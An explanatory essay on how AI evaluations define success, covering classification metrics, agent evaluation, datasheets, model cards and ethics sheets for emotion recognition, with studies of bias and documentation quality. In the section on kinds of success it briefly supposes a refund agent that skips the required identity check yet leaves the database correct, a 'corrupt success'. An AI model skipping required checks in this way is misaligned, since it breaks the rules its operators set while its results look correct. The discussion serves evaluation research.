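# How AI evaluations define task success and capture harms that metrics miss

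## AI tasks, benchmarks, metrics and ethics sheets

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a system a set of inputs, compares the outputs with some standard, and reports the result, usually as a number. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical paper on AI testing, lists several uses for these results: engineers look for errors to fix, buyers choose between models, operators and regulators judge whether a model is ready for use, and researchers learn what it can do.

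An AI task is something people may want to automate with AI, such as translating a text or recognising emotion in it. An AI system is a particular model or program that performs the task. Most evaluations measure systems, but some ethical questions concern the task itself and would remain even if a system never made a mistake.

### From test items to a score

Suppose a company wants software that spots angry messages among the complaints it receives. To evaluate a candidate system, the company collects some messages as test items and pays people to mark each one as angry or not angry. These marks are the reference answers, which researchers often call "ground truth". The company then runs the system on every message and applies a scoring rule that counts an output as right if it matches the reference answer and wrong otherwise. Finally, it summarizes the results in a figure, such as the share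 of messages the system got right. The rule that produces this figure is a metric.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which different teams use to compare their systems. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes a much-cited 2021 definition by Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark is a combination of datasets and a metric that people take to represent a task or a set of abilities. Under this definition, a thousand exam questions with a marking scheme become a benchmark for "reasoning" only when researchers agree to treat the score as a measure of reasoning. Whether that interpretation is justified is a question of construct validity. Sources use these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of countries and the European Union,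 calls a single set of tests an "evaluation". Others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

Matching outputs against reference answers works for multiple-choice questions and for labels like "angry", but works badly for a summary or a piece of advice, where many different answers would be acceptable. For these, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, and a person or another language model grades each output against it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who use a model as the judge to check its grades against human grades on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to focus on qualities that a machine can easily score.

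Metrics fixed in advance are attractive because they make scoring consistent. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they remove the ambiguity of human judgement, which had troubled earlier proposals such as the Turing test, where a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. This is a fair description of the scoring step, but people still chose the messages, decided what "angry" meant and picked the metric, and consistent scoring does not check those decisions.

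Scores also depend on how evaluators run the test, including the wording of the prompt, the model's settings and the number of attempts it gets. If the test items were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and training sets are now so large that outsiders often cannot tell. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST released in January 2026 with a draft guide, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

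### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The software in the example is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. With two categories, it can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In a set of ten messages, the readers marked four as angry. The classifier flags three, two of which the readers also marked.

| | System flags the message | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers marked it angry | 2 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
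| Readers marked it not angry | 1 false positive (FP) | 5 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" here only means that the system reported the thing it was looking for. A false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. Google, in its introductory course on machine learning, builds the standard metrics from these four counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 7/10 = 70%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2/3 ≈ 67%
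- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/4 = 50%

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system sorted correctly. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right, and recall is the share of the angry messages that it found. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the documentation page for a widely used piece of software, gives the formula in counts:

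- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/7 ≈ 57%

So the same ten outputs yield 70%, 67%, 57% or 50%, depending on the metric.

Improving precision often lowers recall, and vice versa. Many classifiers first compute a score for each input, and a person sets the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms but more misses. Whether to favour precision or recall depends on the purpose. For software that screens job applicants, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains that an employer afraid of missing strong candidates would favour recall, while one that mainly wants to filter out unqualified candidates would favour precision.

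*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that researchers most often used these four metrics to report performance on benchmark datasets. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics for machine translation and summarisation, are variants of precision and recall that measure how much a system's wording overlaps with a reference text. All of these metrics are built on counts, and each count weights every error equally.

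### Evaluating an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's booking software. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes these steps as a cycle. The agent observes its surroundings, retrieves what it has stored about the job so far, proposes an action, checks the action against any rules, and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle starts again. An evaluator can compare a classifier's output with one reference answer, but for an agent has to decide which parts of a long record of actions, and which of the resulting changes, count.

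Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company, supplies a vocabulary for this. Each attempt at a test case is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that sentence is in the transcript; the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A grader is any piece of logic that scores some aspect of either one. (Anthropic also uses "task" for a single test case, which is much narrower than an AI task in the sense above.)

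The guide describes a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer, who is often played by a second language model. One grader checks the database to confirm that the refund went through. Others check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, and finished within ten turns. A language model with a rubric then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The evaluator may require a pass from every grader or only a high enough weighted total. Either way, someone has to write the success criterion, the condition a run must meet to count as a success, and someone else could reasonably write a different one.

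Mistakes also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete only about 36% of twenty-step tasks. Results also vary between trials, so evaluators run several and must choose how to combine them. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). Anthropic recommends pass@k metrics where one working solution is enough, and pass^k metrics for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time. Xu recommends reporting cost, delay, robustness and safety violations alongside success rates, since these also determine whether an agent is usable.

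### Datasheets and model cards

A score alone does little to help a buyer decide whether a system suits a particular purpose. The buyer also needs to know, for instance, whose data went into the test and what uses the developer intended. In the late 2010s, researchers proposed standard documents to record this information.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a set of questions for the people who make a dataset, ordered by the stages of the dataset's life. The questions cover why the makers created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. Specific questions include who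 paid for the work and whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and advised against automating the process, because they wanted the makers to stop and think as well as to inform others.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record of the model's intended uses, the uses it is unsuited to, its data, its metrics and the reasons for choosing them. They mainly called for disaggregation, which means reporting results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges observed that the company employed many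 women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so the totals for women and for Black people hid the exclusion of Black women from both kinds of job. Similarly, a model's error rates for women and for Black people can each look acceptable even when its error rate for Black women is high.

### Why ethics sheets cover a whole task

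A datasheet describes one dataset, and a model card describes one model. In *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021), Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada argued that researchers should also document the ethics of the task itself. He published the paper at the 2022 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper defines an ethics sheet as a document, similar to a survey article, that gathers what researchers already know about the ethics of automating a task and sets out the assumptions, choices, trade-offs and ways of reducing harm.

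Mohammad illustrates the gap with software that infers personality traits from what people write or say. Before building such a system, a team can ask whether the science of personality is good enough to support it, which theory of personality it would rely on, and how people might misuse it. These questions are the same for every team working on the task. A model card for one system is a poor place to answer them, partly because they require wide reading of the literature and partly because the people writing it want their own product to look good. Mohammad also worries that such documents attract boilerplate.

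Mohammad also argues that an ethics sheet should be available before a system is built, while a team can still frame the task differently or decide against building a system for a particular use. He contrasts this with datasheets and model cards, which he calls "post-production documents" because people write them once the dataset or model exists. The contrast is slightly overstated for datasheets, since Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data. Still, a team that has begun planning its dataset has usually decided to automate the task, and an ethics sheet is supposed to inform that decision.

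Mohammad concedes that nobody can foresee every harm of a system that does not exist yet, but replies that researchers have made too little effort to anticipate any, and that a written sheet at least gives others something to challenge and revise. Mohammad answers the complaint that sheets will slow research partly by saying that they save time for developers who want to act responsibly, and partly by saying that some slowing down would be good. Mohammad wants different groups to write several sheets for each task, with none treated as official, because small teams miss perspectives and large community efforts tend to settle on points that threaten nobody. A sheet's author may well be a specialist in the task with a stake in its reputation, so I think moving from the system to the task reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. The paper is a position paper with a template, and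 it does not test whether developers who read a sheet build anything differently.

### Emotion recognition and the fifty considerations

The first full sheet was the *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) by Mohammad, a specialist in the field. Automatic emotion recognition uses computers to infer something about emotion from faces, voices, body movements, skin conductance or written text, which is the sheet's main concern. Public health researchers use it to study loneliness and depression, and companies use it to track what customers think of their products. Its use by the military and intelligence services and in education is especially controversial.

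The name covers several different tasks. A system might try to identify what a writer feels, what the writer is trying to convey, or what a reader thinks the writer feels, and these can differ. In the complaints example, people other than the writers marked the messages, so the reference answers record perceived anger. A system that matched every mark would have shown only that it can predict readers' impressions, though a company could easily advertise it as detecting how customers feel. Mohammad holds that no machine can infer a person's true emotional state, and that systems can at best capture some of what people convey or perceive, often inaccurately. Measuring trends across tens of thousands of messages is a more modest and defensible goal than judging what one person feels.

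The template has fifty considerations in five groups, and people writing new sheets may skip those that do not apply and add their own. Ten concern task design. Some of these are about theory, such as whether a system is built on the assumption that faces reliably reveal inner states, for which Mohammad finds little credible evidence. The rest are about automation: who benefits, whether it shifts power to those who have less, and whether the people affected have a say in the design.

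Thirteen considerations concern data. People express emotion in very different ways, but machine learning tends to favour common patterns, so a system that recognises only some forms of expression can suggest to users that the others are abnormal. Labelling can also hide disagreement. If three of five annotators see anger in a message and the dataset keeps only the majority label, the other two readings are lost before evaluation begins. These considerations also cover the people behind the data, including their privacy and their ability to have their information deleted.

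The eight considerations on method cover energy use, the line between helping people manage their emotions and manipulating them, and trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, transparency and privacy. Nine more, on privacy and social groups, apply to all stages of development. They include mass surveillance, the right against self-incrimination, and the privacy of groups, which a system can violate without identifying any individual. The remaining ten are on impact and evaluation. Four of them concern metrics, and six concern matters that metrics do not settle.

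## What an ethics sheet asks about evaluation

Mohammad's ethics sheet on emotion recognition divides its ten considerations on impact and evaluation (numbers 32 to 41) into two groups, "Metrics" and "Beyond Metrics".

The first remark is "All evaluation metrics are misleading. Some metrics are more useful than others." It echoes a saying among statisticians that all models are wrong but some are useful. Mohammad does not argue for it at length, but the complaints example supports it. The same ten outputs gave 70% accuracy and 50% recall, and a manager who hears only the first figure will not know that the system misses half the angry messages. Both figures are correct, but they mislead when someone takes them to mean more than they measure. This is not an excuse to stop measuring, because some metrics are still useful. Recall, for example, does not count false alarms, but it is useful to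 a company that is afraid of ignoring upset customers.

The second group begins with the question "Are we even measuring the right things?" A metric can accurately measure the wrong quality. The company could predict readers' impressions of every message perfectly and still not know whether its customers got their problems solved. But the six considerations under this heading include few other things to measure. Most describe what a team should build or provide, such as explanations, safeguards and a way to challenge a result. Earlier in the sheet, under task design and data, Mohammad gives more help with choosing what to measure.

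### What the earlier considerations settle

In consideration 6, Mohammad asks why anyone should automate the task. The answer largely determines what counts as success. If a company wants to reply to upset customers sooner, it should measure how long they wait, and accuracy at spotting anger is only a means to that end. If it wants to rate its call-centre staff by how angry their customers sound, the same classifier with the same F1 score needs a different evaluation, because a false alarm can now harm an employee. A team that answers consideration 6 with "efficiency" still has no success criterion, and will probably adopt whatever metric its field usually uses.

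Whether a system judges individuals or tracks groups (Consideration 5) determines whether to test it on individual cases or on aggregates. For a monthly trend across ten thousand complaints, random errors on single messages matter little. But an error that grows over time, for instance because customers pick up new slang, could create a false trend, and a test on one month's messages would miss it.

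Consideration 16 is about whether each item has one "right" label or several appropriate ones. When a dataset keeps only the majority label, flagging a message in which two of five readers see anger counts as a false positive. A system that correctly predicted the split among readers would get no credit for it. Mohammad holds that emotion labels are usually more or less appropriate rather than correct or incorrect. If so, accuracy against a majority label partly measures agreement with the majority. But if the dataset keeps every label, someone must tell a valid minority reading from a careless or racist one. Mohammad advises publishing the raw labels alongside any combined version, which at least lets others rescore the system.

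### Empty and adequate answers

An ethics sheet covers a whole task and draws on the literature. A team with a particular system has to answer the sheet's questions again for its own case. The table gives invented answers for the company in the complaints example.

| Consideration | Empty answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32. Reliability | "The system is 70% accurate." | "The system agrees with outside readers on 70% of messages and finds half of those they marked angry. We have not asked the writers what they felt." |
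| 33. Demographic bias | "The system never sees a customer's name or background." | "The false-alarm rate is 12% for native speakers and 31% for second-language writers, among customers who told us their first language." |
| 34. Sensitive applications | "Not for high-stakes use." | "Staff may use the flag to choose which complaint to read first. They may not use it to refuse a refund or close an account." |
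| 35. Testing | "We tested on held-out data." | "We tested on emails and chats from two different years. Recall falls from 50% on emails to 30% on chats." |
| 36. Interpretability | "The system highlights the important words." | "Deleting the highlighted words changes the label in eight cases out of ten. Complaint handlers who tried the highlights understood them." |
| 37. Visualisation | "Managers get a monthly anger chart." | "Each point on the chart shows how many messages it rests on and opens a sample of them." |
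| 38. Safeguards | "Users must follow our terms of service." | "Only complaint handlers see the flag, and the system deletes it when they close the case." |
| 39. Harms from a working system | "Harm will shrink as accuracy improves." | "Even with perfect labels, polite customers would wait longer than angry ones. We check waiting times every month." |
| 40. Contestability and recourse | "Contact us with any questions." | "We tell customers that software sorts complaints. On request, a person rereads the message within five days and can change its priority." |
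| 41. Ethics washing | "We take ethics seriously." | "After writing these answers, we dropped our plan to rate staff by customers' anger." |

The adequate answers are not all reassuring. A false-alarm rate of 31% is bad news, but a reader can do something with it.

### Metrics: considerations 32 to 35

For reliability, the writer must find out how well systems perform the task, by which metric, and against whose labels. Mohammad considers some techniques, such as predicting personality or emotion from physical appearance, so unreliable that they amount to pseudoscience. He thinks better of text as a source, but warns that outside readers supply only perceived emotion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between the emotions readers perceived and those the writers reported. In the study, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own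 posts and marked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each one expressed. Other people and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Against the users' own labels, the average F1 score across categories was 0.40 for the language models, 0.32 for readers who shared the user's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these.

Those scores are low partly because 28 categories make the test hard, and the language models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. The people who wrote the posts also marked what they believed they had expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt. Even so, the usual reference answers for this task come from outside readers, and a system that closely matches their answers may still differ considerably from the writers' own.

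Demographic bias covers two failures, and the writer must look for evidence of both. A system may misread text written by members of a group, or it may misread text that mentions them, for example by rating sentences about women as more emotional. An evaluator can test for bias in how the system reads mentions of a group by swapping the names in otherwise identical sentences. Testing how it reads the group's own writing is harder, because it requires real text from the group and readers who understand it.

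Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, ran this harder kind of test on African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They took 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, half of them rich in features of the dialect, and had three African American speakers of the dialect label that half. They then calculated false positive rates, the share of tweets without anger in which a model reported anger. (This rate is one in six in the ten-message example.) SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false positive rate of 25% on General American English and 60% on the dialect.

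The choice of labellers probably affected how much of this bias the test could detect. Dorn and colleagues found that profanity influenced the models and readers outside the community more than it did the dialect's speakers. If outsiders had supplied the reference answers, some of the models' false alarms would likely have counted as correct. Three labellers cannot represent a whole community, as the researchers acknowledge, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. But the gap is large, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it.

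The writer of an ethics sheet must identify sensitive applications, where people already use such systems, or want to, in ways that affect someone's health, livelihood or freedom. In the general template, Mohammad recommends cautioning against these uses unless there is a clear case for them. In the emotion sheet, he accepts a supporting role, such as helping a patient and a clinician track the patient's moods, but advises against fully automated decisions. He also names uses he considers inappropriate, including raising a person's insurance premium because software has inferred a mental health condition from their posts.

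Naming specific uses matters because general disclaimers are easy to write. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 89% of the sections on limitations contained a disclaimer, such as that the model is not intended for production. A buyer can learn from such a disclaimer that the developer wants to avoid blame, but not which uses would fail or why.

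Consideration 35 covers testing on varied datasets and with several metrics. The sheet's writer must find out how the texts people will feed into a system differ from those in the usual tests. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested Hugging Face's 500 most downloaded sentiment models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral, on 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments. The average F1 score was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.74 in the model cards that gave a score.

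Careless testing by developers doesn't explain all of that gap. The comments came from forums about ten Asian countries and were mostly political, the people who labelled them agreed only moderately with one another, and the 500 models included some made for German and Arabic. Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of developers who reported a score overstated it, but they compared scores from different test sets, so the figure shows how poorly scores carry over to other test sets, not that developers exaggerated. Either way, the practical lesson for someone choosing a model is to test it on their own kind of text.

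### Beyond metrics: considerations 36 to 41

On interpretability, the writer must find out whether anyone can tell why systems for the task give a particular label. Mohammad takes four questions from a survey of the field: whether an explanation is meant for engineers or lay people, whether it is faithful to what the system does, whether people understand it, and how far they trust it. People can trust an explanation that is not faithful. For example, a highlighted swear word may convince a complaint handler that the system has recognised anger, when the system in fact relied on the length of the message and would give the same label without the word. Mohammad recommends considering interpretability from the start of a project, choosing a type of model that is easier to interpret if appropriate, and running experiments that remove or alter parts of the input.

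Emotion analysis often ends in a chart, so the sheet includes a separate consideration for visualisation. The writer must find out whether viewers can trace a trend to the texts behind it. A rise in "anger" among complaints could come from a new product with "rage" in its name, and a summary of the most frequent emotion words would expose the mistake. This consideration is probably the easiest of the ten to satisfy. It matters most for systems that track groups, since nobody reads the individual messages.

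The two-sentence entry on safeguards requires the writer to find out how people could misuse such systems, which harms follow from their known weaknesses, and what would reduce them. More specific measures appear throughout the rest of the sheet, including anonymising texts, reporting results only for groups, and telling people that a machine is making the inference. A good answer for a text system would collect these measures and state which ones the team has put in place.

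Consideration 39 concerns harms that occur even when a system works as designed. An accurate detector of hostility towards a government would help that government persecute dissidents, and better accuracy would make it more dangerous. The writer of an ethics sheet therefore has to find out what happens to people after a correct result. Mohammad recommends a channel for reporting problems, resources to deal with unforeseen harms, and a written record of benefits as well as harms.

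Contestability means that people can challenge what a system has decided or said about them, and recourse means that they can get a wrong result corrected. Mohammad cites Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), who argue that contestability is more important than transparency, partly because people learn how a system works by challenging it. He suggests four kinds of tool. One finds the most similar input that would have received a different label. The others let people try changing the input, compare accuracy across groups and thresholds, or see how confident the system was and which features counted most.

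These are useful tools for exploring a model, but a customer could use all four and still have no one to complain to. The writer must find out who hears a challenge, how quickly, what counts as evidence and whether the decision can change. The template refers to letting "users" contest predictions, but the user of the complaints software is the company. The customer is the one with something to contest and may not know that the software exists, so disclosure (consideration 10) has to come first. Customers also can't produce a document to prove that they were not angry. Since Mohammad regards people as the best judges of their own emotions, a fair procedure would presumably give their word a lot of weight.

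Ethics washing is attention to ethics for the sake of appearances. Mohammad relays advice from a news article, including to welcome constructive dissent and to share one's own shortcomings. The writer must find out whether the documentation has had any effect. The best sign is a decision that changed, such as an abandoned use or a narrower claim. A team can fake this too, but doing so takes more effort than writing a statement of values.

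### Objections to the form

A developer may complain that an ethics sheet supplies questions without procedures or thresholds. For sensitive applications, Mohammad calls for "much higher quality" emotion recognition but does not say how high. The best reply is that no single figure could serve every use. A recall of 50% may be tolerable for tracking a trend but useless for finding people at risk of suicide. Mohammad also expects different societies to set different thresholds. These are good reasons to leave out thresholds but weaker reasons to leave out procedures, because a sheet could still advise a team to name the person who sets the threshold and to set it before seeing the results.

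In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) also decline to rule on what is right or wrong, because they think different people can reasonably hold different values. They spent 16 months on the playbook, a guide for people who build generative models and a much larger project than Mohammad's. It offers considerably more practical help, with checklists, case studies and ways of reducing harm for each stage of a project, including a section on appeals to humans.

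Another objection is that one author will miss perspectives. Mohammad agrees, and explains that he consulted scholars in several fields and posted a draft for public comment. He also calls for several sheets per task, which would help if other people wrote them, but ethics sheets for other tasks appear to be rare. Related work exists under other names. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), for instance, points readers to a handbook on translation and ethics, a journal issue on fair machine translation and a short introduction to the subject. Future sheets could also draw on *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), which collects 1,580 statements of ethical concern from published papers on language technology. For now, though, a reader who distrusts Mohammad's sheet has no alternative sheet to compare it with. The playbook drew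 on 18 experts, but they were all specialists in AI ethics from industry and academia.

Researchers who have taken up the idea have also changed it. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research with large language models, recommends ethics sheets at the start of a project and describes them as sets of questions for a team to ask and answer. Mohammad intended an expert to do the reading once and many teams to use the result. A team that starts from a list of questions has to do the reading itself, and a team in a hurry will not. Ungless and colleagues warn that adopting a toolkit does not solve the problem unless people also reflect.

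A general-purpose chatbot has no single task, so it is unclear which ethics sheet its developer should read. This problem was less pressing in 2021, before the rise of such chatbots. Mohammad allows sheets to overlap and to define tasks broadly or narrowly, which suggests that a chatbot is performing emotion recognition when someone asks it how the writer of a message feels, and that the considerations in the emotion recognition sheet apply to that use. Evaluators can test chatbots on this task. Dorn and colleagues included general-purpose models in their study and found that GPT models also produced more than twice the rate of false alarms for anger on African American Vernacular English.

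The reply works less well for consideration 6. The developer may never have decided to automate emotion recognition, in which case nobody had occasion to ask why it should be automated. A company that builds a complaints service on a chatbot does make that decision and can use the sheet, but an individual who pastes in a friend's message is unlikely to look for one.

Finally, nobody has to act on an ethics sheet, or even read it. One response is for institutions to make good practice a condition of publication. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, requires authors to fill in a checklist on responsible research and expects them to discuss the limitations and possible social effects of their work. Under ACL rules, ethics chairs can also send a flagged paper to ethics reviewers. There is now some evidence on whether authors answer carefully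 when they are required to answer.

### How carefully people fill in such documents

EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, published the completed checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 3,214 checklists from the conference's two largest tracks, which contained 73,922 answers. The checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Five are general, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and 18 are follow-ups. Authors who answer "yes" to a follow-up must point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" must explain why. The researchers used a language model to extract the answers from the files and found three errors when they checked 2,911 items by hand.

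Authors best answered the questions about reproducibility, such as those on their experimental setup. They did worst on the questions about the potential risks of their work and the treatment of human participants, which covers instructions, pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors in the main track, which had 1,809 papers, dismissed the question about risks.

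Many papers involve no human participants, so "not applicable" is often the right answer to the question about them. The 53% also seems to be mostly "not applicable" answers, because the researchers count only 223 "no" answers, explained or unexplained, to the question about risks, about 12% of the papers. Some research on language does carry very little risk, but the question is compulsory and asks only whether the authors discussed any risks. "Not applicable" from such a large share of authors therefore suggests that many did not stop to think about it.

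Of 2,074 explanations for a "no" in the main track, Jinnath and Zhao classed about 45% as inadequate because they were empty or had no more than ten words. This measure is crude, as they concede, because an answer's length doesn't determine whether it is adequate or evasive. Blank answers are harder to excuse, and they were most common for the question on risks. Authors who answered "no" to that question left the explanation blank 17% of the time, compared with 3% for the question about their use of AI assistants.

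In 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%, authors also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that they had created no datasets or models and then that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, which does not match its counts.) Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the sections cited for a "yes" addressed the question, but they came across papers that supported a "yes" on risks with a limitations section covering only technical matters. Authors may have a reason to tick "yes" generously, because an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao summarise, found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates.

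Jinnath and Zhao recommend blocking contradictory answers, requiring a minimum number of words, and having reviewers look more closely at the question about risks. The first would work and take no extra effort. With a minimum length, authors would mostly write longer excuses. Closer review is the most promising because only it gives authors a reader who might object.

The checklist is only indirect evidence about ethics sheets. Authors fill it in about their own paper at submission, after the work is done, which is what Mohammad designed ethics sheets to avoid. The checklist is better evidence about what happens when a busy team receives a sheet's questions as a form.

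Model cards, which developers usually write voluntarily, show a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of them as they stood in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. The cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth. Reporting of evaluations may have improved since 2022, but the later sample is small and the method different.

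The figures for sentiment analysis, the task closest to Mohammad's sheet, are worse. Kadasi and colleagues had four people read the cards of the 500 models in their study. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96% of the cards, nothing on unsuitable uses in 99%, and nothing on evaluation in 74%. However, the top 100 models account for more than 99.99% of downloads, and the more popular models tended to have fuller cards, so these percentages overstate how often a typical user encounters such gaps.

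Some researchers hope that language models can write model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a model drafted cards from developers' published files but left some sections empty, and considerably more when it had no research paper to draw on. People can write cards fairly quickly when the information exists. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes for each. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write a card. Forty minutes is enough to write down what is already known about a model, but not to test it on another dialect or set up an appeals process.

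## What it means for an AI system to succeed at a task

An AI system succeeds at a task when its results meet a criterion that someone has set. That criterion depends on earlier choices, most of which people make before running any tests.

### From purpose to threshold

The table sets out these choices for an invented example, an online shop that wants an AI agent to handle refund requests.

| Step | What someone decides | The shop's decision |
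|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Customers with a valid claim get their money back quickly |
| Task formulation | What the system takes in and what it does | The agent reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, and issues or refuses a refund |
| Construct | Which quality to measure | How well the agent handles a request |
| Proxy | Which observable quantity stands in for that quality | The refund recorded in the database, compared with the one an experienced employee would have given |
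| Success criterion | What a single run must achieve | The order number and the amount both match |
| Threshold | How good is good enough overall | 95% of 500 test requests |

Every step can leave something out. Handling a request well includes explaining a refusal clearly, but the proxy covers only the money. Task formulation also determines which cases the system will handle, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the choice of "prediction universe". If the agent answers only chat messages, its test results won't cover customers who phone. According to *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), benchmark criteria are simpler than many real goals, so an answer can meet them and still lack nuance or miss a safety requirement.

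Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, documented a real chain of this kind. One of them spent six months with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. Its project manager hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance, and planned to learn this from dealers' past decisions. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads and only as inconsistent ranges. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, and the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

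The models did little better than a coin flip for people with credit scores close to 500, and the company eventually halted the project. One analyst blamed the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart. This is a sensible explanation of why the team could not predict the proxy, but the team was no longer discussing the original question of what makes a lead good for a dealer.

### Six things people call success

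Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund 60 for a kettle that arrived broken. If someone says the agent succeeded, they could mean any of the following.

1. The output is correct. The agent tells the customer that she is entitled to 60, and she is. It may still forget to issue the refund.
2. The agent completed the task. The database now contains a refund of 60. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations between agents and users, checks the final state of the database in this way.
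3. The agent kept the rules. The shop requires it to verify a customer's identity before paying. If it skips the check and the customer happens to be honest, the database looks exactly as it should. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success.
4. The customer is better off. She may instead have spent forty minutes in a chat to get credit at a shop she never wants to use again.
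5. Nobody else is worse off. A lenient agent could attract fraud, which the shop then pays for by raising its prices. An agent that takes all the easy requests could leave the staff with nothing but angry ones.
6. The task was worth automating. If the kettles keep breaking because the packaging is too thin, thicker packaging would help customers more than an excellent refund agent.

An evaluator can easily check correctness, completion and rule-keeping from the transcript and the database. To learn whether the customer is better off, someone has to ask her or find out what happened to her afterwards. *A call for a critical look at the metrics for success* (Rakova, 2020) points to a recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE for assessing how AI systems affect well-being, which uses both objective and subjective data. Measuring effects on other people requires data about people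 who never spoke to the agent. Test runs cannot show whether the task was worth automating, however many there are, because that requires comparing automation with the alternatives.

These kinds of success can also conflict. Suppose the shop accepts claims for 30 days and a customer files hers on day 31 because she was in hospital. Refusing the claim would follow the rules, but paying it would leave her better off. The shop could reasonably count either outcome as a success, but it has to decide which before scoring the run. Few evaluations could cover all six kinds, but anyone who reports a "success rate" can at least state which kind they measured.

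### The argument for scrutinising the target

The case for examining success criteria, rather than only the scores, has four premises:

1. A score measures performance against a target.
2. The target stands in for a purpose.
3. Several targets can stand in for the same purpose, and they can rank systems differently.
4. The choice among them affects who benefits.

If all four hold, whoever picks the target is making a decision that affects other people, and should be able to explain it.

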